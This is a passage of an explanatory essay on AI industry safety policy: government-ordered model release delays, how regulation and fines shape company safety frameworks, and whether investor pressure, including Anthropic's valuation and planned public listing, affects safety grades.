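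Governments ordered or requested some of the delays, so these should not be counted as voluntary sacrifices by the companies. The US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 model on national security grounds within days of its June 2026 release. OpenAI first limited its GPT-5.6 model to trusted partners at the government's request (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #77*).

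Regulation may also explain part of the change in safety frameworks. Companies added detail as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. But California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, which gives managers a reason to promise less. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have created a lasting alternative.

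Anthropic and OpenAI have the best safety grades, even though they have depended on outside investors. Alphabet and Meta can pay for much of their AI work from profits, so they should have the better grades if investor pressure were the main threat to safety. One reason they don't may be that investors who disliked Anthropic's and OpenAI's missions stayed away. Those who invested in Anthropic have done well. Investors valued it at $380 billion in February 2026, the month it defied the Pentagon, and SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* later put its value at nearly $1 trillion.

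Public investors may be less accommodating. Before the listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some might pay less for the stock because of Anthropic's duty to its mission. Anthropic must also pay for the computing power it has committed to buy, and Rosenbacke and colleagues expect the money behind such deals to keep companies from slowing down. Most of that pressure would come after the decisions and grades described here, when Anthropic's founders do have a majority of the votes.
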